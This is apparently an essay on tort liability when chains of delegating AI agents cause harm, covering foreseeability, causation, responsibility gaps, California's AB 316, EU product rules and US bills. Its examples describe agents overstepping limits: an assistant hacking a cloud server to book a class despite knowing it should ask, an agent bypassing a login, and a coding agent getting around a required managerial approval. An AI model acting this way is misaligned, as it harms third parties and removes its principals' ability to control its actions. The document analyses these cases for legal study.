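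The *Wagon Mound* cases reached opposite results about a single fire. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, which drifted to a wharf where welding sparks set it alight. In 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected the wharf owner's claim for fire damage. The evidence was that the crew couldn't have known the oil would burn on water, although they could have expected it to foul the wharf. In 1966 the same court allowed a claim from the owners of two ships damaged in the fire. This time the evidence was that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a slight risk of fire, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing. The court reasoned that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a slight risk if there is no reason to run it.

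In spring 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together more than twenty lawyers, officials and company representatives to discuss these questions. The resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), distinguishes between foreseeing a risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it comes about. A duty generally requires a foreseeable risk, and damages require a foreseeable type of harm. The manner generally doesn't have to be foreseeable. The paper cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion. The workmen who had left the lamp could foresee burns, so it didn't matter that they couldn't foresee an explosion.

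In IMDA's example, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose money through bad trades, and both are financial loss. That similarity doesn't seem enough to make the theft foreseeable, because bad trades hurt the company or its clients, while theft hurts strangers. As in *Palsgraf*, the victim may be unforeseeable even when the type of harm is foreseeable.

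American courts are less consistent about the manner of harm. Abungu lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons claims fail, but also cites *Bunting v. Hogsett*, in which a collision sent an engine around a circular track until it hit a train in a second crash, injuring a passenger. The court still held that the injury was foreseeable.

A useful way to choose the description is to ask why the conduct was careless. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because she may shoot somebody. The American Law Institute's current summary of tort law limits liability to the risks that made the conduct wrongful, so the adult isn't liable if she drops the gun on her foot and breaks a toe. This test rules out descriptions as broad as "something bad might happen", which would make every accident foreseeable.

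### Why length seems to make harm unforeseeable

The defendants' argument runs as follows.

1. Each handoff adds choices that nobody further up the chain can predict.
2. So nobody further up can foresee the final act.
3. A person is negligent only if she could have foreseen the harm.
4. So nobody further up was negligent.

Scholars often make versions of this argument. Abungu cites the lawyer Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's builders cannot. Huberman adds that, because machines learn, nobody may be able to trace the harm they do to a wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user.

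An example with invented figures shows where the argument holds and where it fails. Suppose the agent at each handoff picks one of four equally likely ways to do the job, and each handoff has an independent 5% chance of dropping the user's limit.

| Handoffs | Possible paths | Chance of any one path | Chance that at least one handoff drops the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 16 | About 6% | About 10% |
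| 5 | 1,024 | About 0.1% | About 23% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | About 0.0001% | About 40% |

With four options at each of five handoffs, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible paths, so nobody could predict which one the job will take. But if each handoff has a 5% chance of losing the limit, the chance that it gets lost somewhere is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. A longer chain therefore makes harm of the general kind easier to foresee, even though the exact path becomes harder to foresee. Similarly, someone who runs a lottery can't foresee which ticket will win, but would be careless not to have the prize money ready. The argument goes wrong by moving from the final *act* in its second step to the *harm* in its third.

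Real handoffs aren't independent. In MasDrift, most losses occurred at the first handoff, and losses did not become steadily more common with depth, so the last column probably rises too fast. But even if one shared weakness made all the handoffs succeed or fail together, the chance of losing the limit would stay at 5% however long the chain was. A longer chain would be safer only if the extra agents stopped to check with the user, or refused to make a payment that nobody had clearly authorised.

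A 10% chance of losing the limit doesn't by itself prove negligence. Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

$B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose one job in 50 in the invoice chain includes a false bill for $20,000, and that C pays everything whenever the limit is missing. The chance that the limit is missing after the chain's two handoffs is 0.0975, so the chance of a false payment is about 0.2% per job (0.0975 × 0.02) and the expected loss is about $39. Attaching the owner's own message to each brief would cost far less. On these figures, a company that left it out would be careless even though 998 jobs in 1,000 end without a false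 payment, much as the ship's crew were careless about a very unlikely fire.

### Whether an agent's act can break the causal chain

A defendant who could foresee the harm may still say that someone else caused it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers and ordinary people both treat a second person as the cause of the harm, instead of the first, if the second brings it about freely, deliberately and knowing what he is doing. In one of their examples, a smoker throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken and a forest fire follows. The smoker caused the fire if a breeze fanned the flames, but a stranger caused it if the flames were dying and he deliberately poured petrol on them.

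A second person's act relieves the first of liability only if it is free. In *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a covered market. Willis and then Ryal, a stallholder, each picked it up and threw it away. It exploded in Scott's face, and he lost an eye. Shepherd was still liable because the two men were only protecting themselves and the goods. Abungu sees early reasoning about foreseeability in Justice Blackstone's dissent.

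An AI agent's act resembles the petrol in some ways and the breeze in others. C chose to get around the login despite having evidence that it lacked permission, and on the functional view of intention it did so to get the record. If a human clerk at an unrelated firm had done this, the owner and company X could reasonably say that the clerk caused the break-in. According to Abungu, the legal scholars Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that an AI system's unforeseeable actions often break the link between a human's mistake and the victim's injury.

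The principle makes less sense when the second actor is software. Hart and Honoré's stranger takes over responsibility because he is a person who can answer for the fire. C can't answer for anything, so if its act broke the chain, responsibility would disappear. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons, commenting on the UK taskforce's draft, noted that the law typically assigns responsibility to the person or company whose voluntary act or omission caused the harm. If only people can act voluntarily in this sense, a court has to look past C to the people who built it, supplied it or gave it the job.

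It is better to treat C's act as Hart and Honoré treat events that no person brings about. An ordinary breeze doesn't break the causal chain, but an extraordinary coincidence can. The question then is how extraordinary it was for an agent in C's position to get around a login. That is close to asking whether the break-in was foreseeable, so calling the agent "autonomous" doesn't give a defendant a separate excuse.

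Someone whose job was to guard against an act isn't excused just because another person freely chose to commit it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and he had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took. In version one, the fraudster acted freely and deliberately, but the owner's approval was required partly to catch people like him. His choice therefore hardly excuses a company whose agent lost that requirement.

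### Unpredictability as a developer's choice

Abungu argues that developers shouldn't be able to use unpredictability as a defence, because they chose to give up predictability in exchange for performance. Engineers always leave some things out when they define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and leaves it to others to find the water. AI developers similarly choose large neural networks over simpler models that people could inspect, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better. They then train agents by specifying a reward and letting the agent find its own way of earning it.

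Abungu argues that continuing with opaque systems despite known risks is a choice, in response to the possible objection that opacity is a property of complex systems that nobody chose. Abungu sees developers' heavy spending on research into how their models work as a late attempt to deal with a problem they created by putting performance first. It doesn't help developers that the whole industry builds models this way, because courts have often held that a common practice was careless.

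The reply about choice is weaker than it looks, because no decision tree could do C's job and the alternative to an opaque agent is often no agent at all. But developers of delegation chains also make smaller choices that affect how predictable the chain is, such as whether a sub-agent sees the user's own words, whether it can make payments and whether anyone can inspect what it did. Those choices have practical alternatives, so Abungu's argument seems stronger when applied to how agents are connected than to the models inside them. Abungu mentions sub-agents only briefly, as additional points of failure that make oversight harder.

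Under the proposal that follows, courts should leave the law alone where injured people can already prove foreseeability without much difficulty. They should decide duty using a broad category instead of detailed factual inquiries. They should keep those inquiries for breach and proximate cause, so that a developer can still show that it took reasonable care.

The effect would vary by state. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm is foreseeable at the duty stage, so nothing would change there. In Iowa and Nebraska, judges presume a duty but can reject it for reasons of policy, and Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. New York's courts examine the facts of each case before recognising a duty. There, Abungu would have them accept as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of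 a developer's autonomous agent. (Misalignment means that the agent behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended.)

Abungu gives the example of a hospital whose agent wrongly assigns a heart patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Under New York's approach, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this particular interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data, and might win before the case reached a jury. Under the proposal, the family would get past that stage but would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death wasn't too remote.

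The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected to removing foreseeability from duty, arguing that people can't take precautions against what they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, that compensation is a goal as well as prevention, and that developers might respond with more transparent designs. The last point holds only if developers can foresee at least the general danger, which they probably can.

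The proposal wouldn't help the invoice owner or the supplier. It covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that can carry out many steps with little or no supervision. Abungu restricts it to personal injury because tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money, and to keep liability from growing too far. The argument that developers shouldn't benefit from unpredictability they created would apply equally to a lost payment, but the case for changing the duty rule would be weaker.

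### How far liability could spread

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks ordinary negligence law can already handle most of these cases. A defendant needs to foresee only a category of harm. Everyone knows that AI systems make errors, and the consequences of an error are usually clear from the task. A driving system may crash, and a system that reads medical scans may miss a tumour. Whoever relies on the system takes a known risk, and the court asks whether taking it was reasonable.

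This depends on the system having a fairly narrow task. Herbosch warns that with more autonomous systems, even the category of harm could be unpredictable. By late 2026 this warning already applies to some products. An agent that can use a browser, write programs and delegate to other agents has no single task from which to infer the likely harm. Its developer can still list the main dangers, such as unauthorised payments, deleted files, leaked data and break-ins. In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose using existing research on autonomy, complexity and adaptability to define such categories of foreseeable harm and reasonable steps that developers can take against them.

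According to Abungu, the law professor Gabriel Weil would go further and have courts hold developers liable if they could reasonably anticipate the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil would make this change under proximate cause, not duty. But Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the need to prove negligence among the main weaknesses of current law, so broadening foreseeability wouldn't be enough. Also, no company could pay for the worst disasters afterwards, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for some of that risk.

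A broader category allows more people to sue. Cardozo gave the classic warning in a 1931 case about careless accountants, against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An agent that leaks a database could harm millions of people its developer had never heard of. Some members of IMDA's group feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market, though they were discussing strict liability, not negligence.

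Negligence law limits this liability in several ways. A company that took reasonable care isn't liable, however many people its agent harmed. Herbosch notes that negligence law also sometimes restricts claims for purely financial loss. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. But it also concluded that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input (Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*), and A&O Shearman reports that a developer may be liable if it created a "source of danger". An orchestrator, which delegates to other agents, does a great deal without human input, so its developer may be more likely to be liable than the developer of the model inside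 it.

### The assistant that hacked a server to book a class

IMDA's group tested these rules on an invented case. Alice uses a general-purpose assistant for everyday jobs. With every new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase or accessing sensitive data that she hasn't already authorised. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The assistant needs a document containing her personal details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance, so the assistant breaks into the provider's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and identity thieves then use the leaked data.

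The assistant's written reasoning shows that it recognised the break-in as a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice. It decided to go ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group generally agreed that each party could foresee that its own carelessness might cause damage. For a duty to exist, Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship, or "proximity", between the parties. If the company that provides the assistant owed a duty to the cloud provider and to everyone whose documents leaked, it might owe one to the whole world. A claimant could reply that the company intends its product to be used at scale, and that people expect the company to fix security problems.

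On remoteness, some members of the group thought that hacking a server was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from booking a class. GovTech Singapore's chief technology officer similarly writes in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* that even a generous reading of predictability "wobbles" here. Other members replied that everybody knows agents do unexpected things, so the unpredictability was foreseeable. IMDA notes that this reply doesn't work without a defined type of harm. Without one, it is as vague as saying that something bad might happen.

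The type of harm is easy enough to define, though, as an agent getting past an access control to finish a job. The group had even heard of a smaller real case, in which a coding agent was trying to release a bug fix that needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. Getting around a missing manager to finish a job seems much the same as getting around a missing server, although only the second would be a crime if a person did it.

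The terms of use stated that the assistant might take unexpected actions and that Alice was responsible for them. IMDA treats such warnings mainly as a way for a company to show that it took care, or to limit its duty. They could also count against the company, because a warning about unexpected actions is evidence that the company expected some. If the warning is so general that Alice can't tell what to guard against, it also does little to protect her.

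The group also considered that the break-in might have happened even though everyone in the case had taken reasonable care. The cloud provider and its customers would then bear their own losses under negligence law.

### What a user, a deployer and a developer can each foresee

IMDA suggests judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She could write a sensible instruction, and she did. She could in theory have watched the assistant at midnight, but constant supervision would defeat the purpose of using it.

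Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, gives a reason to judge such users leniently. People predict one another's behaviour fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and a culture. They apply the same habits to AI systems, which sound human but can fail in ways that no human would. The paradox, Rane argues, is that developers are best able to foresee the harm, because they can test the system, but currently have little incentive to do so. Rane therefore wants courts to ask what each party knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, about how the system tends to behave.

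Long chains widen the gap between what users and companies can foresee. The owner can't know that each handoff might drop her limit if she doesn't know her agent delegates. Company X knows that A delegates. X can't test A with every agent A might find, but it can test A with several unfamiliar ones, including some that ignore what A tells them. X also knows that A can't see inside B. B's unpredictability is itself a reason for X to keep payments behind a check that doesn't depend on B.

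A deployer may know the setting better than the developer does, but the model less well. Herbosch would ask whether the deployer chose an agent suited to the job and supervised it as closely as the danger required. A firm that gives a general-purpose agent access to its bank account can foresee wrong payments without knowing how the model works. Users can be careless too. The UK taskforce, as reported by Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of someone who follows an AI system's driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that there is a safer one. A court would probably reduce that person's damages.

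### The false payment and the break-in

Applied to the invoice chain, this gives roughly the following picture.

| Party | Version one: false payment | Version two: break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Foresaw wrong payments and set a limit to prevent them | Had no reason to expect it |
| Company X, which supplies A | Could foresee that a limit might not survive a handoff | Could foresee in general that an agent A finds might get around access controls |
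| Company Y, which supplies B | Could foresee that B might leave out a limit or reword the job | Much the same as X |
| Company Z, which supplies C | Could foresee incomplete briefs and false invoices | Could find out by testing how C behaves at a login |

In version one, X can't plausibly say that the harm was too remote. Asking for approval before paying is a standard way to catch false invoices, so losing that limit is careless because a false invoice may get paid. That is what happened, and it doesn't matter that X couldn't predict B's wording. The owner did what a reasonable non-technical user would do, though a court might ask whether she knowingly gave the assistant more access to the firm's account than it needed.

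Her loss is purely financial, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for such losses unless the parties had some special relationship, leaving the rest to contract law. She has a contract with X but has probably never heard of Y or Z. A court could therefore find that Y and Z could both foresee her loss but owed her no duty.

In version two, the supplier has little chance against the owner. Asking an assistant to check invoices doesn't create an unusual risk of a break-in, and a reasonable person wouldn't have thought to write a message that ruled one out. X is a more plausible defendant, because it could have had A tell every agent A hires to use only the access given to that agent. But the supplier would have to show that C would have obeyed, and B might have left the instruction out of its brief.

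The supplier's best claim is against Z. Z built C to look things up on suppliers' websites, where suppliers are the people C is most likely to harm, so the supplier isn't a stranger to Z in the way Helen Palsgraf was to the railroad. If Z gave C a browser and no rule to stop at a login, that was careless because C might get past one. Z could still win if it had tested C thoroughly and had reasonable safeguards. The supplier's costs of investigating the break-in may also count as purely financial loss, which would give Z another defence.

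The date could decide the case, because courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. At the start of 2026, Z might have persuaded a jury that nobody expects a bookkeeping agent to break into anything. The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions became public later that year, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* notes that the Hugging Face disclosure nearly coincided with the UK taskforce's statement. A company that put C on the market in December without testing how it behaves at a login would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have known.

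## Sharing liability among several companies when nobody intended the harm

The supplier in version two can at least start by suing company Z. Liability for the false payment in version one is harder to assign. A may have left out the owner's limit, B may have turned "get them ready" into "clear", and C paid without checking whether anyone had authorised it. Each company can truthfully say that the payment wouldn't have happened without the others. And if C's break-in surprised even a company that had tested its agent carefully, a court might find nobody at fault.

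### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about government officials. So many people contribute a little to a public decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the *responsibility gap* in a 2004 article about machines that keep learning while in use. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough, and that nobody may meet those conditions for learning machines.

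A full account of what everyone in the chain did and knew would distinguish the two. If it showed that several people had each been a bit careless, the problem would be many hands, and investigators would still have to divide the blame. If it showed that everyone had acted reasonably, there would be a gap, and further investigation wouldn't close it. Version one looks like many hands. Version two is a gap only if X, Y and Z all took reasonable precautions and C broke in anyway.

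Some scholars doubt that such gaps are common. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, the communication scholar Martin Hilbert finds human choices at five points: the objective a system optimises, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. Hilbert argues that people who can't predict every output are still responsible for known kinds of failure. This argument works well for break-ins, which became a known kind of failure during 2026. But people can make acceptable choices at all five points, so Hilbert's scheme is more useful for finding where fault might lie than for showing that someone must be at fault.

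The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom it can find, question, prosecute and replace. She notes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. In the invoice chain, X, Y and Z each have directors, but nobody holds office over the combination of A, B and C, which may have produced the false payment.

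### Measuring each company's contribution

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula for how responsible each contributor is:

$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party's act. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any of the remaining six could change the result alone, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. A party whose act wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

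Applied to version one, the formula gives different answers depending on how the companies' mistakes combined.

| How the mistakes combined | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding any one of the three would have prevented the payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's missing limit or B's rewording was enough to mislead C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A left the limit out, and B would have dropped it anyway | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

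In the second row, correcting A's mistake alone would have changed nothing, because B's rewording would still have misled C. One other thing has to change before correcting X's mistake makes a difference, so $k$ is 1. Z has a degree of 1 in every row, because a check by C would always have stopped the payment.

The third row follows Chockler and Halpern's example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Y is like Billy because its agent was just as careless as X's but had no limit left to drop.

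If ten agents each made a mistake that would have been enough by itself to cause the harm, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each company a degree of responsibility of only 1/10, although none of them had behaved better than a company whose agent was the only one at fault. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, reports that people judge group members in a similar way. It describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The formula predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple test of whether each player had made the difference to the result, and better than how far off each player's count was.

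However, a court couldn't use these numbers as shares of the damages. They don't add up to one, and rescaling them gives odd results. Z would owe a third of the loss in the first row and half of it in the second, although C did the same thing in both. The owner also has a degree of 1 in every row, because without her request there would have been no payment.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to have, given what she knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The owner reasonably expected A to respect her limit, so her blame is close to zero. If one job in 50 includes a false bill, and X should have expected C to pay whatever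 it received, X's blame for leaving out the limit is 1/50. That may seem low because it doesn't reflect how easily X could have avoided the mistake. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a party had, so a court would still need something like Learned Hand's test to decide whether X was careless.

### Four kinds of liability without intent

Srinivasan argues that vicarious liability, such as an employer's for an employee, requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that no such authorisation survives when agents delegate across companies. But vicarious liability usually requires less than that. A delivery firm is liable for an accident that its driver causes by speeding, even if it has forbidden speeding. The bigger obstacle is that C isn't an employee, and businesses usually aren't liable for the wrongs of independent contractors.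 Even if a court treated C like an employee of Z, X could argue that Z was at most a contractor, and that nobody at X had hired it.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes, regardless of intent. Under the American component-parts rule, the maker of a sound component generally isn't liable for the finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component. If a boiler company fits a good valve to the wrong boiler, the boiler company is responsible. Srinivasan points out that the rule assumes fixed components, whereas an AI agent may pick B and C while the job is running. A court would have to decide whether X had assembled a product that included B and C, even though X never specified either.

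It arguably had. A boiler company that let a machine order valves from whichever supplier answered first would still be selling its own boilers, and X similarly built A to recruit other agents. But B recruited C, so Y may have assembled part of the product too, and X had no chance to test the combination. American product liability also rarely covers purely financial losses, so the owner might not get her money back even if she won on this point.

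Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one of the liable defendants, who then have to sort out their shares among themselves. Suppose the owner loses $20,000, a court finds X 50% at fault, Y 30% and Z 20%, and Z is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, she gets a total of $16,000 from X and Y. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $20,000 from X, which can then claim $6,000 from Y and may have to absorb some or all of Z's $4,000.

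Srinivasan objects that nobody can work out each company's causal contribution without a record of what the agents passed to one another. Joint liability solves part of that problem, because the owner no longer needs to prove each company's share of the fault. But she still has to prove that each company she sues contributed to the loss, which requires knowing roughly what happened at the handoffs.

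Strict liability goes furthest, because a defendant can owe compensation even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. It is the most direct way to compensate someone harmed in a responsibility gap. But blasting at a quarry normally has one operator, while three companies ran agents in the invoice chain, which the owner started.

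The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, has drafted a model state bill that would instead treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability among the companies in the model's value chain. A separate model bill from the institute would make developers of these AI models strictly liable, while leaving negligence and product claims in place. In the invoice chain, this could put liability on the developer of the model inside C, possibly a fourth company that has never dealt with the owner or the supplier. That company couldn't have seen B's brief, but it could have trained its model to check for authorisation before making a payment.

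### Treating AI agents as agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives a general reason to stop looking for intent.

1. Much of the law makes liability depend on what the one who caused the harm intended or knew.
2. AI agents don't have intentions in the way that humans do.
3. So people could escape liability by giving a job to an AI agent instead of a person.
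4. Nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent.
5. So the law should judge the use of AI agents by objective standards.

An objective standard compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI agent acted reasonably. Where the law already requires reasonable care or a higher standard of care, they would not exempt AI agents. Ayres and Balkin would also have courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.

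Ayres and Balkin defend this by asking why the law ever considers a defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. Without that requirement, people might hold back lawful speech for fear that a court would misunderstand it. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and won't keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

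This is the weakest part of Ayres and Balkin's argument, because people have to pay the damages or serve the sentence. Suppose the federal hacking law used their standard. If the owner had been careless about what her agents might do, she could be guilty of an intrusion she never intended, while someone who broke in by hand would be guilty only if he meant to. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this when they discuss defamation. They keep the ordinary rules for a person who prompts a model and publishes the result, with adjustments for the known risk of false output. The objection is also much weaker when only compensation is at stake.

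In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which autonomous agents held on to goals and formed new strategies, and propose factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate whether something is a legal person from whom the law should hold responsible for its behaviour. Under this approach, if C kept trying to get past the login after the portal denied it access, a court might treat the intrusion as intentional and attribute it to Z. This could be harsh on Z if it had installed good safeguards. Ayres and Balkin's main test would take those safeguards into account, though their presumption about foreseeable consequences could produce a similar result.

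Neither approach determines which company pays. Ayres and Balkin discuss a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third offers to the public, and they would give each company a duty that fits its role. When an AI agent writes the prompt, they would look at how that agent was designed. A's brief to B is such a prompt, so a court would ask whether X designed A reasonably.

But X, Y and Z might each pass that test. It might be reasonable for X to expect another company's agent to ask before paying anything, for Y to assume that A's brief was complete, and for Z to read "clear" as an instruction to pay. The owner would then lose her money even though every company had behaved reasonably.

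A 2023 Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have removed the need to prove intent for AI-related securities violations unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. If that exception required a company to prove its own precautions, the rule would suit delegation chains well, because the companies have the records and the victim usually doesn't.

### California's AB 316

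Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state enacted this rule as AB 316 in October 2025, after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law creates no new claim, and its effect depends heavily on which defences it leaves available. Z can't argue that C acted on its own, but because the law expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, Z can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected C to get around a login. The two arguments rely on much of the same evidence. According to a California Legislature analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it did not affect,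 so its narrow scope was deliberate.

Srinivasan objects that when several companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which of them loses the defence. The wording appears to cover all of them, since each developed or used an AI system. The case is harder if X says that A did nothing wrong and that C caused the loss. X didn't develop C, so a court would have to decide whether X "used" C when A found B and B found C. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. X can therefore still blame the companies Y and Z, even if it can't blame their software.

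The owner "used" AI as well, so if the supplier sued her over the break-in, she couldn't argue that the agents had acted autonomously. She could still argue that she had no reason to expect a break-in.

### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from December 9.

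Several of the directive's articles fit delegation chains well. A component can be intangible, and it need only be "inter-connected with" the product. The manufacturer of the main product is liable for a defective component if the connection was within its control. That includes connections made by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". X designed A to connect to other companies' agents, so it arguably consented to B and C in advance. X would reply that it can't consent to something it has never heard of. The directive doesn't define how specific the consent must be, so courts will have to decide.

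Y and Z could also be liable as component makers, and an injured person could then recover full compensation from any liable company. Z would avoid liability if it proved that the defect came from the design of the product containing its component, so it would have a reason to blame A's handoffs. A fraudster's part in the harm wouldn't reduce any company's liability. The directive wouldn't apply to B if B were a free, open-source agent written outside any business.

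The directive also helps claimants with proof. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can rebut these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could reopen the responsibility gap for a new kind of failure.

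None of this would help the invoice owner or the supplier if they were in Europe. The European Union directive compensates only natural persons, for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally, so it wouldn't cover a firm that paid a false invoice. It would cover the pedestrian hurt by a drone in Gabison and Xian's example if the drone or its software was defective. It might also cover a user whose coding agent deleted family photographs along with the rest of a home directory.

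The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that suffer purely financial losses must therefore rely mostly on their contracts and on national law, which differs between countries.

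### Bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would create federal safety requirements for the most capable models. Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states could adopt stronger rules. Civil penalties punish a company but don't by themselves compensate its victims.

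A later discussion draft does deal with victims. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The supplier in version two is plainly a third party. It is less clear whether the owner is one, since she is X's customer but a stranger to Z. The liability would also fall on the model's developer, which may not be X, Y or Z. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed.

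Other proposals also focus on developers. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes a draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a deployer may have to pay if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then try to recover the money from the developer.

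That provision is meant to protect victims when a developer is missing, but it could make the owner of a small business pay for harm caused by an agent she didn't know existed. If Z is bankrupt, the deployer of C might be Y, whose agent hired C. But a supplier's lawyer might also argue that the owner's firm deployed the whole chain by putting A to work.

None of these bills is law.

### Contract terms that pass the liability on

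Companies can decide by contract who pays, without waiting for legislation. Business software terms commonly make the customer solely responsible for how it uses the product and for the results. X's terms might state that the owner is responsible for everything A does, "including through third-party services". If she accepted them, X would have a strong defense against her claim for the false payment, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms.

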